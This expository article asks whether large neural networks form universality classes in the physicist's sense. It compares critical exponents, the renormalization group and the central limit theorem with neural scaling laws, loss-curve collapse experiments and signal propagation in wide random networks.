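# Universality classes as a model for architecture-independent behavior in large neural networks

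## Universality classes in physics and scaling laws in neural networks

In statistical physics, a universality class is a set of systems that behave alike at large scale although their small-scale details differ. They share certain exponents, which determine how fast a quantity such as density or magnetization changes near a phase transition, and the shape of the curve it follows. Physicists developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s to explain an unexpected similarity between fluids and magnets near their phase transitions. Researchers who study large neural networks have since borrowed it. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) place current large language models in a single universality class, arguing that their error falls with size and training at rates that do not depend on the details of their design.

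A physicist can predict how xenon behaves near its critical point while knowing almost nothing about xenon atoms. If large networks formed a universality class in the same sense, researchers could predict some of their behavior without examining their internal workings. How much they could predict depends on why the method works for xenon and how closely a network's error curve resembles a phase transition.

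### A fluid and a magnet with the same exponent

As water is heated in a sealed vessel, the pressure rises with the temperature, and the liquid gets less dense while the vapor gets denser. The difference between them disappears at 647 K, water's critical point. Thomas Andrews observed the critical point of carbon dioxide, at 304 K, in the nineteenth century. Thirty years later Pierre Curie, who had found the temperature at which iron loses its magnetism, realized that the two phenomena were similar. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* (Pelissetto and Vicari, 2002) begins its history of the subject with these two observations.

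The closest magnetic counterpart of a fluid is a uniaxial magnet, a crystal in which each atomic magnet, or spin, points up or down along a single axis. Below the critical temperature most spins agree and the crystal has a net magnetization; above it, up and down cancel. (Many of the crystals in the experiments are antiferromagnets, in which neighboring spins prefer to oppose each other. Reversing the sign of every second spin turns the one case into the other.)

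Physicists describe both transitions with an order parameter, a quantity that is zero on one side of the transition and nonzero on the other. Lecture notes from MIT use the magnetization for a magnet and, for a fluid, the density minus its critical value. Write t = (T − Tc)/Tc for the relative distance from the critical temperature Tc. Just below Tc the order parameter M follows a power law:

M ≈ B |t|^β

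The power β is a critical exponent. The coefficient B changes from one substance to the next, so physicists call it a non-universal amplitude, but β stays the same. In the measurements that Pelissetto and Vicari collected, β runs from 0.324 to 0.341 for the liquid–vapor transition and from 0.315 to 0.34 for uniaxial magnets, with error bars as wide as 0.02 for the magnets. Their best theoretical value is 0.3265. An experimenter who moves eight times closer to the critical temperature therefore sees the order parameter fall by about half, whether the sample is a fluid or a magnet.

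The oldest theory of such transitions, Lev Landau's, is equivalent to the mean-field approximation, which replaces the neighbors of each spin with their average and so ignores fluctuations. It gives β = 1/2 for every transition, which disagrees with experiment, as Europhysics News (1983) noted in an article on the physicist Kenneth Wilson. With that exponent, moving eight times closer to the critical temperature would cut the order parameter to about a third. The exponent is different again for a thin magnetic film. The two-dimensional Ising model, the simplest model of a uniaxial magnet, has β = 1/8, so the same move leaves more than three quarters of the magnetization.

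The Ising model also shows why a fluid and a magnet might be related. It puts a spin of +1 or −1 on each site of a lattice, lowers the energy when neighbors agree, and adds a term for an external magnetic field. If +1 instead means that a cell holds a molecule and −1 means that it is empty, the same equations describe a crude gas whose molecules attract their neighbors. The chemical potential, which controls how many molecules enter, replaces the field. Stanley (1999), in *Scaling, universality, and renormalization*, lists the liquid–gas critical point and the uniaxial ferromagnet as two cases of one model. Real fluids are not confined to lattices, and they lack the magnet's exact up–down symmetry. Pelissetto and Vicari report that the missing symmetry affects only corrections that fade near the critical point, while the leading behavior stays identical.

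Agreement in a class goes beyond a single number. Add an external field H, and the magnetization depends on two variables, t and H. Near the critical point this dependence takes a restricted form:

M = |t|^β f(H / |t|^Δ)

Here Δ is a second exponent, about 1.56 for three-dimensional fluids and uniaxial magnets, and f is the scaling function (strictly a pair of functions, one for each side of Tc). Measuring M against H at twenty temperatures gives twenty curves. Dividing M by |t|^β and H by |t|^Δ collapses these curves onto f. Rescaling both axes by material-specific constants then brings different members of the class onto the same f. In an early example from 1945, E. A. Guggenheim divided the densities and temperatures of eight fluids by their critical values and found that all eight coexistence curves coincided. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) uses Guggenheim's figure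 as the standard example.

The dimension of space, the symmetry of the order parameter, and the range of the interaction largely determine which universality class a system belongs to. Leo Kadanoff stated the first two as a hypothesis in 1971, adding that within a class "only the names of the variables are changed". The symmetry depends largely on how many components the order parameter has. It has one in a uniaxial magnet, two in superfluid helium, and three in a magnet whose spins can point in any direction.

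| Class | Dimension of space | Components of the order parameter | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ising | 2 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Ising | 3 | 1 | 0.3265 |
| XY (superfluid helium) | 3 | 2 | 0.349 |
| Heisenberg (magnets with no preferred axis) | 3 | 3 | 0.369 |
| Mean field | above 4 | any | 1/2 |

The last line rescues Landau's theory in a sense, since its exponents are correct in more than four dimensions.

The three-dimensional values are close enough to have misled people. Kadanoff's 1971 table lists 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon and 0.359 for superfluid helium, so Batterman, working from the same table, puts helium in a class with the fluids. Physicists now assign helium to the XY class. A single exponent, measured with an error of a few percent, was not enough to distinguish the two classes.

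Even a careful power-law fit can give the exponent of the wrong universality class if it covers the wrong range of data. Fluids of charged particles have long-range electrical forces, so for years many physicists expected some of them to show mean-field exponents. Early experiments seemed to support this. Pelissetto and Vicari describe a consensus that all ionic fluids belong to the Ising class, but that the Ising exponents may appear only extremely close to the critical point. Farther out, the data cross over to mean-field behavior.

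### The renormalization group, step by step

Near a critical point, a fluid contains droplets of liquid inside bubbles of vapor inside larger droplets, at every size from a few molecules up to the correlation length, the distance over which one part of the system still influences another. The correlation length grows without limit as t approaches zero. Kadanoff reasoned that if the system looks much the same at every intermediate size, the spacing of the atoms should not matter, and it should be possible to remove it from the description.

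Batterman illustrates the procedure with a square sheet of 81 spins, grouped into nine blocks of nine. Each block becomes a single spin that points the way most of its spins do, so a block with five up and four down becomes one up spin. This averages out the small-scale detail. The picture is then shrunk threefold so that the new spins sit as far apart as the old ones did. The last step is to find the interaction strengths that would make ordinary spins behave like these block spins. Batterman admits that this step is something of an art, because the new spins usually interact in ways the old ones did not. For example, spins two sites apart may now affect each other directly. The result is a new system of the same general kind, with new values for its interactions. Repeating the procedure traces a path through the space of possible interactions.

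Wilson turned this picture into a quantitative theory. In his Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (1982), he dates the central papers to 1971 and 1972.

Each round of coarse-graining with blocks of side b divides the correlation length, measured in lattice spacings, by b. If the correlation length starts out finite, repeated rounds shrink it toward zero, and the system ends up completely ordered or completely disordered. Only a system exactly at its critical point has an infinite correlation length, which stays infinite after every round. Such a system can approach a fixed point, a description that coarse-graining leaves unchanged. Systems that flow to the same fixed point form a universality class, even if they start from different descriptions, as two crystals with different chemistry do.

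Near the fixed point, one round multiplies each small departure from it by b^y, where y depends on the kind of departure. If y is positive, the departure grows and the detail is relevant; if y is negative, it shrinks and the detail is irrelevant. The exponents that Pelissetto and Vicari give for the three-dimensional Ising class imply y₁ = 1.59 for distance from the critical temperature and y₂ = 2.48 for the external field. The most persistent irrelevant detail has y = −0.84. When the block size doubles, the distance from the critical temperature grows threefold, while the most persistent irrelevant detail shrinks to 56 percent of its former size. After ten doublings, the temperature distance has grown about 60,000 times and the irrelevant detail has shrunk to 0.3 percent of its original size.

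The effects of the material's infinitely many other details die away even faster. An experimenter therefore has to tune only the temperature and the field (in a fluid, temperature and pressure) to reach the critical point, and the choice of crystal hardly matters once these are right.

The exponent β follows in a few lines. In d dimensions, the part of the free energy per unit volume that is singular at the critical point obeys

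F(t, H) = b^(−d) F(b^y₁ t, b^y₂ H)

once the irrelevant details have gone. The magnetization is, up to a sign, the rate of change of F with H, so it picks up an extra factor b^y₂:

M(t, H) = b^(y₂−d) M(b^y₁ t, b^y₂ H)

If H is zero and we choose the block size so that b^y₁ |t| = 1, then M is proportional to |t| raised to the power (d − y₂)/y₁. With d = 3 this gives (3 − 2.48)/1.59, or about 0.33. The calculation uses no property of water or of any crystal. The coefficient B, however, depends on how far a given change of temperature moves a particular material along the relevant direction, which varies with the forces between its molecules. A theory of the fixed point predicts β, Δ and f, together with certain ratios of coefficients, but not B itself. Philosophers still dispute how much of the explanation this procedure provides.

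Real samples are finite and never exactly at Tc, so their paths run toward the fixed point, pass close to it, and then leave along a relevant direction. They show universal behavior because of this close pass. If a sample starts too far away, its path never gets close enough to the fixed point for the irrelevant details to fade, as happens with the ionic fluids outside their narrow Ising range.

### The central limit theorem as the simplest case

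The central limit theorem is an instance of this machinery that needs no physics. It states that the sum of many independent random variables with the same distribution and finite variance, once centered and rescaled, approaches the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Jona-Lasinio's *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* derives the theorem with the same steps that Kadanoff applied to spins. Adding two independent copies of a variable with mean zero merges them into a block, and dividing the sum by √2 restores the original spread. The Gaussian is a fixed point because, when the two copies are Gaussian, the rescaled sum has the same distribution as each copy.

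Cumulants show how other distributions approach it. They are a series of numbers that describe a distribution: the first is the mean, the second the variance, the third measures lopsidedness and the fourth the weight of the tails. For a Gaussian, every cumulant beyond the second is zero. Cumulants of independent variables add, so the cumulant of order k for a sum of n variables is n times that of a single one. The standard deviation of the sum is √n times larger. To compare shapes regardless of width, divide the cumulant of order k by the standard deviation to the power k, which contributes a factor n^(−k/2). The standardized cumulant therefore changes as

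n × n^(−k/2) = n^(1−k/2)

For a sum of n independent copies of a random variable, the skewness (the standardized third cumulant) falls as 1/√n, and the standardized fourth cumulant falls as 1/n. Waiting times between random events, for example, follow the exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2 and a standardized fourth cumulant of 6. For the sum of a hundred waiting times, these drop to 2/√100, or 0.2, and 0.06. A fair coin, scored +1 and −1, has no skewness and a standardized fourth cumulant of −2, which a hundred tosses reduce to −0.02. Once standardized, both totals are already close to the same Gaussian curve, even though waiting times are continuous and a coin toss has only two values.

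Jona-Lasinio's analysis near the fixed point gives the same rule for each doubling, which multiplies a small departure of order k by 2^(1−k/2). For k = 3 the factor is 0.71 and for k = 4 it is 0.5, so these details shrink and are irrelevant. For k = 1 the factor is 1.41, so a nonzero mean grows and must be removed by centering, much as an experimenter has to tune a magnet to its critical temperature. For k = 2 the factor is 1, so the variance stays the same.

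The central limit theorem can be described in the vocabulary of critical phenomena. The sum of n independent variables, each with standard deviation σ, has a spread of σ n^(1/2). The exponent, 1/2, is the same for coin flips and waiting times, but the coefficient, σ, differs between them. The bell curve is the scaling function.

Without finite variance, the limit changes. The Cauchy distribution resembles a bell curve, but its tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. Amir (2019) shows in *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem* that the sum of n Cauchy variables is again a Cauchy variable, n times as wide, whereas under the ordinary theorem the spread grows as √n. The average of a thousand Cauchy measurements is therefore exactly as uncertain as a single measurement.

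More generally, suppose the probability density falls off at large x as 1/x^(1+μ), with μ between 0 and 2. The spread then grows as n^(1/μ), apart from possible logarithmic corrections, and the shape approaches one of the Lévy stable laws. When μ is below 1, the largest single term grows as fast as the whole sum, so one rare event can outweigh all the others combined. In *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group*, Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010) obtain these laws as fixed points of the same kind of transformation with a different rescaling factor (2 instead of √2 for the Cauchy case), and study which starting distributions flow to each. The heavy-tailed variables form a continuous family of further classes, with exponents that depend on μ.

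The tails separate these classes from the Gaussian one. Amir points out that for infinite-variance variables the limit depends only on the tails, even when the power law holds only at very large values. A variable could look Gaussian across its ordinary range and still belong to a Lévy class because of events that occur once in a million draws, which sums of a few hundred draws would not reveal.

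The central limit theorem fails in another way for spins at a critical point, because they are not independent. In the Ising model well above Tc, distant spins are effectively uncorrelated, and fluctuations in the sum of a block of N spins grow as √N. At the critical point of the three-dimensional model, correlations extend across the whole block, and y₂ = 2.48 implies that the fluctuations grow as N^0.83. Jona-Lasinio describes a critical point as this kind of deviation from the theorem.

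### Loss curves of neural networks

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its architecture stays fixed while the weights change, and specifies the number of layers (depth), how many numbers each layer passes on (width), and the operations that connect the layers. Nearly all large language models use versions of one architecture, the transformer. In a training run, an optimization program starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step using a stream of examples. Two runs of the same architecture from different random starts end with different weights.

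When a network receives an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The pattern of activations that encodes the input is the network's representation of it. Representations and weights are part of the network's microstructure, which corresponds to molecules and their positions in a physical system.

The counterpart of a bulk measurement is the loss, which measures how wrong the network is on average. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed. If that probability were always 1/8, the loss would be ln 8, or about 2.08, and if it were always 1/4, the loss would fall to about 1.39.

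Larger networks with more training have lower loss, and over wide ranges the decline follows a regular curve. A scaling law is a fitted power law for that curve:

L = E + A C^(−γ)

L is the loss, and C can stand for the number of weights, the amount of data or the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations). The exponent γ determines how fast the loss falls as C grows, and A is the coefficient. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large C becomes. A language model always has some irreducible loss because the same opening words can continue in many legitimate ways, and no model can predict with certainty which one a writer chose.

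Language-model exponents for compute tend to be small. If γ = 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes only about 11 percent of the reducible loss, L − E, and halving that loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. A small exponent also makes the coefficient matter more. If two architectures share E and γ = 0.05, but the second has a coefficient 10 percent lower, the first needs (1/0.9)^20, or roughly eight, times as much compute to match its loss. This ratio is the second architecture's compute multiplier, and it is the same at every scale because the exponents agree. Physicists would class the coefficients as non-universal amplitudes, but the difference between them could decide which architecture a company pays to train.

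Fitting the law takes some care, because E and γ trade off against each other. The formula becomes a straight line with slope −γ on logarithmic axes only if E is subtracted first. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits one set of training results both ways and gets an exponent of 0.044 with E set to zero and 0.065 with E free, in which case the fitted E is near 0.99. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits six models from Pythia, a family of openly released language models, and finds that omitting E changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten. Two groups could therefore report different exponents for networks that scale identically if only one includes E. Physicists face a similar problem with specific heat, where a smooth background adds to the power law. Pelissetto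 and Vicari warn that the background cannot be neglected when the exponent makes the singular part stay finite.

The constant in such a fit also depends on what the experimenter held still. Liu and Gore write the loss of a language model as a sum of separate power laws:

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

Here τ measures training time, m is the width, ℓ is the depth, and L₀ is the irreducible loss, set by the unpredictability of the text. If this form is right, the loss of a network that is widened at fixed depth and training time will level off above L₀, because the depth and training terms remain. A deeper network would level off at a lower loss. The exponent also depends on which quantity is scaled. In the same scheme, the loss falls as the one-third power of model size and of data, but only as the one-sixth power of compute, because an optimal budget splits each increase in compute between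 the two.

Liu and Gore define a universality class of scaling laws by its exponents alone, so changes in architecture or data may alter c₁, c₂ and c₃ but not the exponents. In the Ising case the exponents come from a fixed point, and the theory also specifies which details could change them. A fitted scaling law does not by itself explain its exponents or show what could change them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model, good over the range of the data, with slopes that can differ between regimes. For the training results with exponents of 0.044 and 0.065, a fit with two regimes gives 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale. The single exponent may be an average over both regimes, much as a fit to an ionic fluid that straddled its crossover would give an exponent that belongs to neither class.

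## What would count as a universality class of neural networks

Suppose two architectures had exactly the same fitted exponent. That alone would not put them in one universality class as physicists use the term. Researchers apply the word universality to four claims of rising strength:

1. Shared form: the systems all follow power laws, though perhaps with different exponents.
2. Shared exponents: the powers agree, though the coefficients may differ.
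3. Collapse: whole curves coincide after a rescaling of their axes.
4. Irrelevance: someone has shown that the differences between the systems fade at large scale, and that this is why they agree.

A universality class in physics involves all four. Liu and Gore's definition for neural networks requires only shared exponents.

### How each claim can hold without the next

The Ising model follows power laws of the same form in two and three dimensions, but the exponent β differs. Language models can also share a form but have different exponents. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares several architectures, each with its own compute-optimal training recipe. Adding a boundary operator, a small component that barely affects running time, makes the loss fall with a larger exponent. The proposed reason is that the operator helps a larger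 fraction of the layers in deeper networks, and compute-optimal networks get deeper as compute grows. In renormalization terms, the operator would then be a relevant detail.

Two curves can share an exponent without collapsing onto each other. For example, (1 + x)^(−1/3) and (1 + x²)^(−1/6) both fall as x^(−1/3) at large x. Near zero, the first falls linearly, as 1 − x/3, and the second quadratically, as 1 − x²/6, so no stretching of the axes can turn one into the other. Finite magnets behave similarly. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, note that changing the topology of an Ising lattice can change its curve of magnetization against temperature. Joining the opposite edges of a sheet of spins, for example, changes the curve but not the critical exponents.

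Collapse without irrelevance is harder to spot, and it has misled scientists before. Neurons in a dish fire in bursts, called avalanches, whose sizes and durations follow power laws. The time courses of long and short avalanches collapse onto one curve, which some neuroscientists took as evidence that the tissue operates at a critical point. Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, found the same pattern in a simulated network far from any transition. The power-law exponents were 1.42 for size and 2.11 for duration, near the 3/2 and 2 expected at criticality, and the avalanche shapes collapsed. But the network recovered from a disturbance within milliseconds, whereas a critical system recovers slowly. The power laws remained even when Touboul and Destexhe replaced the neurons with independent random units. The relation between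 the exponents did distinguish this network from a critical one. According to the theory of critical avalanches, the two exponents imply that average size should grow as duration to the power 2.64, but in the simulation the power was 1.50.

The central limit theorem gives an example of how to show that a detail is irrelevant. Doubling the number of terms in the sum multiplies a small skewness by 0.71, whatever caused it. A comparable result for networks would need a definition of coarse-graining, a fixed point, and a calculation of which changes in architecture or data shrink as the coarse-graining is repeated. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) do this in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* for a class of weakly nonlinear networks trained on data with power-law statistics, and sort perturbations into relevant and irrelevant ones.

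It is not obvious that this extends to practical networks. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) points out that nothing fundamental forces the space of network theories to contain suitable fixed points. Even if it does, it is unclear how close a network's representation must be to a fixed point to belong to the class, or whether it would still belong after further training.

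### The exponent of a pendulum

An exponent can be universal for a much simpler reason than a fixed point. The period of a pendulum might depend on its length, the mass of the bob, the strength of gravity g, and the angle θ from which it starts. The only combination of length, mass and g with units of time is the square root of length over g, so

period = C(θ) √(length / g)

A pendulum's period is proportional to the square root of its length, whether the bob is brass or wood and whether it hangs on Earth or on the Moon. The coefficient varies with gravity and with the angle of release; a pendulum released from the horizontal takes 18 percent longer per swing than one released from a small angle. If time is measured in units of √(length/g), the curves of angle against time collapse onto one another for all pendulums released from the same angle. The exponent follows from the units alone,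 and neither it nor the collapse requires coarse-graining.

Dimensional analysis depends on having the right list of quantities, and the list above omits the radius of the bob. With the radius included, C may also depend on the ratio of radius to length, and units alone no longer guarantee the square root. For a solid ball with a radius one-tenth of the length, the correction to the period is only 0.2 percent, but we need mechanics to find that out. Dimensional analysis has to assume which quantities a theory can leave out, while a renormalization calculation derives this.

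Some network exponents may have similarly elementary origins. Liu and Gore attribute the 1/depth term in their loss formula to averaging. If many layers make independent errors of equal size, the mean squared error of their average falls as one over the number of layers. Their toy model also has a second regime, in which successive layers act like small steps along a smooth path and the loss falls as one over the cube of depth. Either explanation would apply to many architectures without involving a fixed point. An exponent from averaging can be reliable, but predicting when it will change requires checking whether the layers' errors are independent.

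### Power laws and critical points

A power law in model size does not by itself indicate a critical point. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) lists the textbook critical power laws for specific heat, magnetization, susceptibility and correlation length. An experimenter sees these only by tuning the temperature. A neural scaling law relates loss to model size, and it holds over wide ranges without anyone tuning the network to a transition.

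A closer physical counterpart is a finite magnet held exactly at its critical temperature. Its typical magnetization falls as a power of its width, with an exponent of about 0.52 for the three-dimensional Ising class. To apply this to networks, a researcher would have to identify which quantity corresponds to temperature and show that the power law breaks down when that quantity moves away from its critical value.

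Power laws have many other sources. The survey *Complex Systems* (2011) reports that there are several mechanisms and probably no unified theory. Touboul and Destexhe recall one of the oldest examples, a monkey at a typewriter with 26 letters and a space bar, hitting every key equally often. Each additional letter makes a particular word 27 times rarer, but there are 26 times as many words of the new length. If the words are ranked from most to least common, their frequency falls roughly as rank to the power −ln 27/ln 26, or about −1.01. Word frequencies in real text follow a similar law. The monkey's keystrokes are independent, so its power law can't come from being near a collective transition.

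A universality class can exist without a critical point. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* explains that any stable fixed point defines one. For example, the bell curve of the central limit theorem is a fixed point that involves no phase transition. Critical points are special because their long correlation lengths extend the power laws over many scales.

### Other meanings of universality

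Despite its name, the universal approximation theorem has little to do with universality classes. Under the theorem, a network with one hidden layer and a suitable nonlinearity can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired if the layer is wide enough. "Universal" here refers to the range of functions that one kind of network can represent. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right weights, and two architectures that both satisfy it could still improve at different rates.

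Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, use "universality" to mean that the same features and circuits recur in separately trained networks. Features and circuits are microstructure, which typically differs between members of a physical universality class. Networks could therefore share exponents and a scaling function without sharing any circuits.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, use "universality" more broadly still, to cover similarities in performance, dataset statistics, and learned representations. They compare these similarities to the renormalization group and to convergent evolution, in which species facing similar problems arrive at similar solutions. They consider both analogies apt, but the two lead to different expectations.

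Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, because both benefit from a sharp image and a lens is a good way to form one. The two eyes still differ. In vertebrates, the nerve fibers run in front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which creates a blind spot. Octopuses have no blind spot because their nerve fibers run behind the retina.

If networks resemble one another for the same reason these eyes do, the cause is their shared task and data together with the pressure to perform well. The resemblance should then grow as networks improve and weaken as their tasks diverge, and it may extend to fine details where one solution is clearly best. Under renormalization, networks would agree at large scale whether or not the agreement was useful, while their details would still differ. Simon and colleagues cite a result that fits the evolutionary explanation better. Image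 generators built on two different architectures, the transformer and the U-Net, produce nearly identical images when they start from the same random noise, which is far more detailed agreement than a shared exponent.

### Do training curves collapse?

Qiu and colleagues tested for collapse in the loss curves of entire training runs. They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million weights to predict either the next pixel in small images or the next character in records of chess games. They also trained a simpler architecture, the multilayer perceptron, on an artificial regression task. Within each group they varied the width and gave every network its compute-optimal amount of training, meaning the amount that puts it on the frontier of lowest loss for a given compute budget. They then normalized each curve:

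ℓ(x) = [L(x t*) − L₀] / [L(t*) − L₀]

Here t* is the length of the run, x is the fraction completed, and L₀ is the estimated irreducible loss. Every normalized curve ends at 1.

The curves for different sizes nearly coincided. With a constant learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps), the normalized curves differed about as much as runs of one network from different random seeds. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves differed less than those runs did for as much as the last half of training. Qiu and colleagues call this "supercollapse".

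Supercollapse is somewhat less remarkable than it sounds. The normalization divides each run by its own final loss, which forces the spread to zero at the end of training and cancels random fluctuations that persist through the run. Qiu and colleagues calculate that dividing by the average final loss instead would return the spread to the level of the seed variation. The result still shows that changing the width adds very little variation of its own.

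For a constant learning rate, the collapse follows from an ordinary scaling law. Suppose that, in suitable units,

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

where t is the number of training tokens and p the number of weights. Compute is proportional to t times p. Minimizing the loss at fixed compute gives μ t^(−μ) = ν p^(−ν), so at the end of a compute-optimal run the two terms have the same ratio, r = ν/μ, at every size. The normalized curve becomes

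ℓ(x) = (r x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

and p has dropped out. If both exponents were 1/3, for example, every network would have 1.5 times its final reducible loss after one-eighth of its training. Any mechanism that produces this sum of power laws also produces the collapse, so the collapse cannot reveal which mechanism is at work. A decaying learning rate bends the curves away from power laws, but they still collapse. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a model of the noise in training, in which the schedule distorts the curves of all sizes by nearly the same factor.

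The collapse is easy to break. It fails if the constant subtracted from the loss is far from L₀. In the chess experiments, it failed when the amount of training grew as the 1.2 power of model size instead of the estimated optimum of 1.02. It also failed for the perceptrons when Qiu and colleagues used one learning rate for all widths instead of adjusting it with the μP rule. Small models reached almost the same final loss with either method, but their normalized curves already differed.

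*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to language models with roughly 100 million to 3.9 billion weights, changing width, depth and batch size together. For the curves to collapse, three things have to match across sizes: the shape of the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per weight, and the optimizer's averaging time as a fraction of the run. The standard optimizer, AdamW, has an averaging time because it shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so the current weights are in effect a running average of past updates. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not collapse, and the models do not meet these conditions. They all trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so the 7-billion-weight model saw ten times as many tokens per weight as the 70-billion-weight one.

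In a simplified formula from the same paper, for a constant learning rate, networks with identical exponents have different normalized loss curves if they are trained on different numbers of tokens per weight. With an exponent of 0.35 for both model size and data, a network trained on 20 tokens per weight has a reducible loss 62 percent above its final value a tenth of the way through the run. At 234 tokens per weight, the reducible loss at that point is 37 percent above its final value.

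When the conditions did match, the models' curves collapsed tightly at 80 tokens per weight. At 20 they deviated slightly early in training, and at 234 the larger models' curves drifted away near the end, although their loss on held-out text did not. The curves aligned closely enough to expose a problem in one run with 1.8 billion weights, caused by a numerical error in the code that computed the loss. The raw loss rose visibly only after 90 percent of training, but comparison with a smaller model's curve placed the start of the problem near 60 percent.

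Bergsma and colleagues got the best alignment by dividing by the final loss without subtracting an irreducible part. This is contrary to what Qiu and colleagues found, and Bergsma and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. This choice affects how impressive the collapse is, because a large constant left in both numerator and denominator pulls every curve toward 1 and makes differences in the reducible loss look smaller.

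Liu and Gore report a collapse within the Pythia family. They fit each model's loss with the training-time term of their formula plus a constant for that model. After they subtract the constants, the losses fall on one curve, which suggests that even the coefficient of the training term is the same at every size. However, the fit fixes the exponent at 1/3 in advance and gives each model its own constant.

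Loss curves can also collapse onto one another when network size stays fixed and the training method changes. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same network with different learning rates and different overall weight sizes, but kept the ratio of the two the same across copies at every step. In 26 comparisons, the loss curves differed by a median of 0.0025. Changing the random seed in one representative network shifted the loss by more, 0.011 to 0.016, but the matched runs shared their starting weights and data order, which made a close match easier.

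The mechanism is still unknown. A symmetry would be an obvious explanation, because if rescaling the weights left a network's output unchanged, only the ratio could matter. But when Liu and colleagues altered the normalization layers to bring the network closer to that symmetry, the mismatch grew about 3.5 times. They repeated the experiment with several architectures, including mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, and the same rule held each time. Each comparison involved a single architecture, however, so the experiment does not show that different architectures share a curve.

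In the tests by Qiu and colleagues and by Bergsma and colleagues, the tight collapse also occurs across sizes within one family. A fluid and a magnet share one scaling function, but Qiu and colleagues say that different architectures, datasets and training algorithms lead to different universal curves.

In the closest experiment to such a comparison for language models, Bergsma and colleagues overlaid curves from their two model families, at 20 tokens per weight and with similar averaging times. The families differed in vocabulary, data mixture, nonlinearity and context length, and the curves collapsed only loosely. Both families were variants of the GPT-2 transformer, and normalization forces every curve to end at 1. Two smoothly falling curves can look alike under those constraints, so a loose match is weak evidence that they follow the same function.

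## Idealized networks for which universality classes have been derived

For some networks simpler than language models, researchers have calculated which differences between networks fade at large scale. This can't be determined from the loss curves of trained language models. A few of the results meet the full physical definition of a universality class. Most of these simpler networks are untrained, so their weights are still random.

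### Wide networks with random weights

In a multilayer perceptron, each neuron takes all the outputs of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, sums the results, and adds a constant called a bias. The total is the neuron's preactivation. The neuron then applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to this total. One common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

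A neuron that receives n outputs adds up n terms with independent random weights. If the biases are Gaussian and the weights have mean zero and a finite variance proportional to 1/n, then by the central limit theorem the preactivation becomes Gaussian as n grows, whether the weights are Gaussian or take one of two values with equal probability. The first layer is an exception because its number of inputs is fixed. The shape of its weight distribution can affect the variances in later layers, though those layers still become Gaussian. Weights with infinite variance would lead to Lévy laws instead.

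For a single input, a very wide layer then has only one statistic that matters, the mean squared preactivation K. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, follow K from each layer to the next:

K_next = C_b + C_W ⟨φ(z)²⟩

Here φ is the activation function, the brackets denote an average over a Gaussian z with variance K, C_b is the variance of the biases, and C_W is n times the variance of the weights. Averaging over one layer to get the statistics of the next resembles averaging over blocks of spins, so each layer corresponds to one round of renormalization. Roberts and colleagues call the process "representation group flow", which has the same initials as renormalization group flow in physics.

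ReLU sets the negative half of the Gaussian to zero, so the average of φ² is K/2. With no biases, each layer multiplies K by C_W/2. At C_W = 1.9, a hundred layers shrink K to 0.6 percent of its starting value, and at 2.1 they multiply it by about 130. K stays constant only at C_W = 2, known as Kaiming initialization. Roberts and colleagues call such a network critical. They also require that small differences between inputs neither grow nor shrink exponentially.

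### Classes of activation function

At the critical setting, activation functions fall into classes according to the fixed point of K and how K behaves near it.

| Class | Examples | Fixed point of K | Behavior with depth ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-invariant | ReLU, linear | any value | K stays constant |
| Vanishing fixed point | tanh, sine | 0 | K falls as 1/ℓ |
| Half-stable | GELU, SWISH | about 3.6 and 14.3 | K approaches as 1/ℓ from one side and moves away on the other |

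The tanh function is S-shaped and passes through the origin with slope 1. A tanh network is critical at C_W = 1 with no biases, and for small K the recursion becomes K_next ≈ K − 2K², which gives K ≈ 1/(2ℓ) in deep layers. For a sine activation, the recursion is K_next ≈ K − K², which gives K ≈ 1/ℓ. After a hundred layers, K is about 0.005 in the tanh network and 0.01 in the sine network. K decays with the same exponent, 1, in both networks, but the coefficients differ. Any further detail of either function affects only terms that shrink faster with depth.

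A smooth function φ belongs to this class if it is zero at zero, has a nonzero slope there, and gives a negative coefficient of K² in its recursion. Designers can leave the class by fine-tuning the curvature of φ so that the K² term disappears, and K can then fall as 1/√ℓ instead.

This class is looser than a universality class in physics, because a second exponent can vary within it. This exponent describes how fast the difference between two similar inputs of equal size fades. Adding z²/2 to tanh, for example, leaves the exponent of K at 1 but changes the second exponent from 1 to 0.8. Roberts and colleagues get a fixed value only by restricting the class to odd functions, such as tanh and sine, for which φ(−z) = −φ(z).

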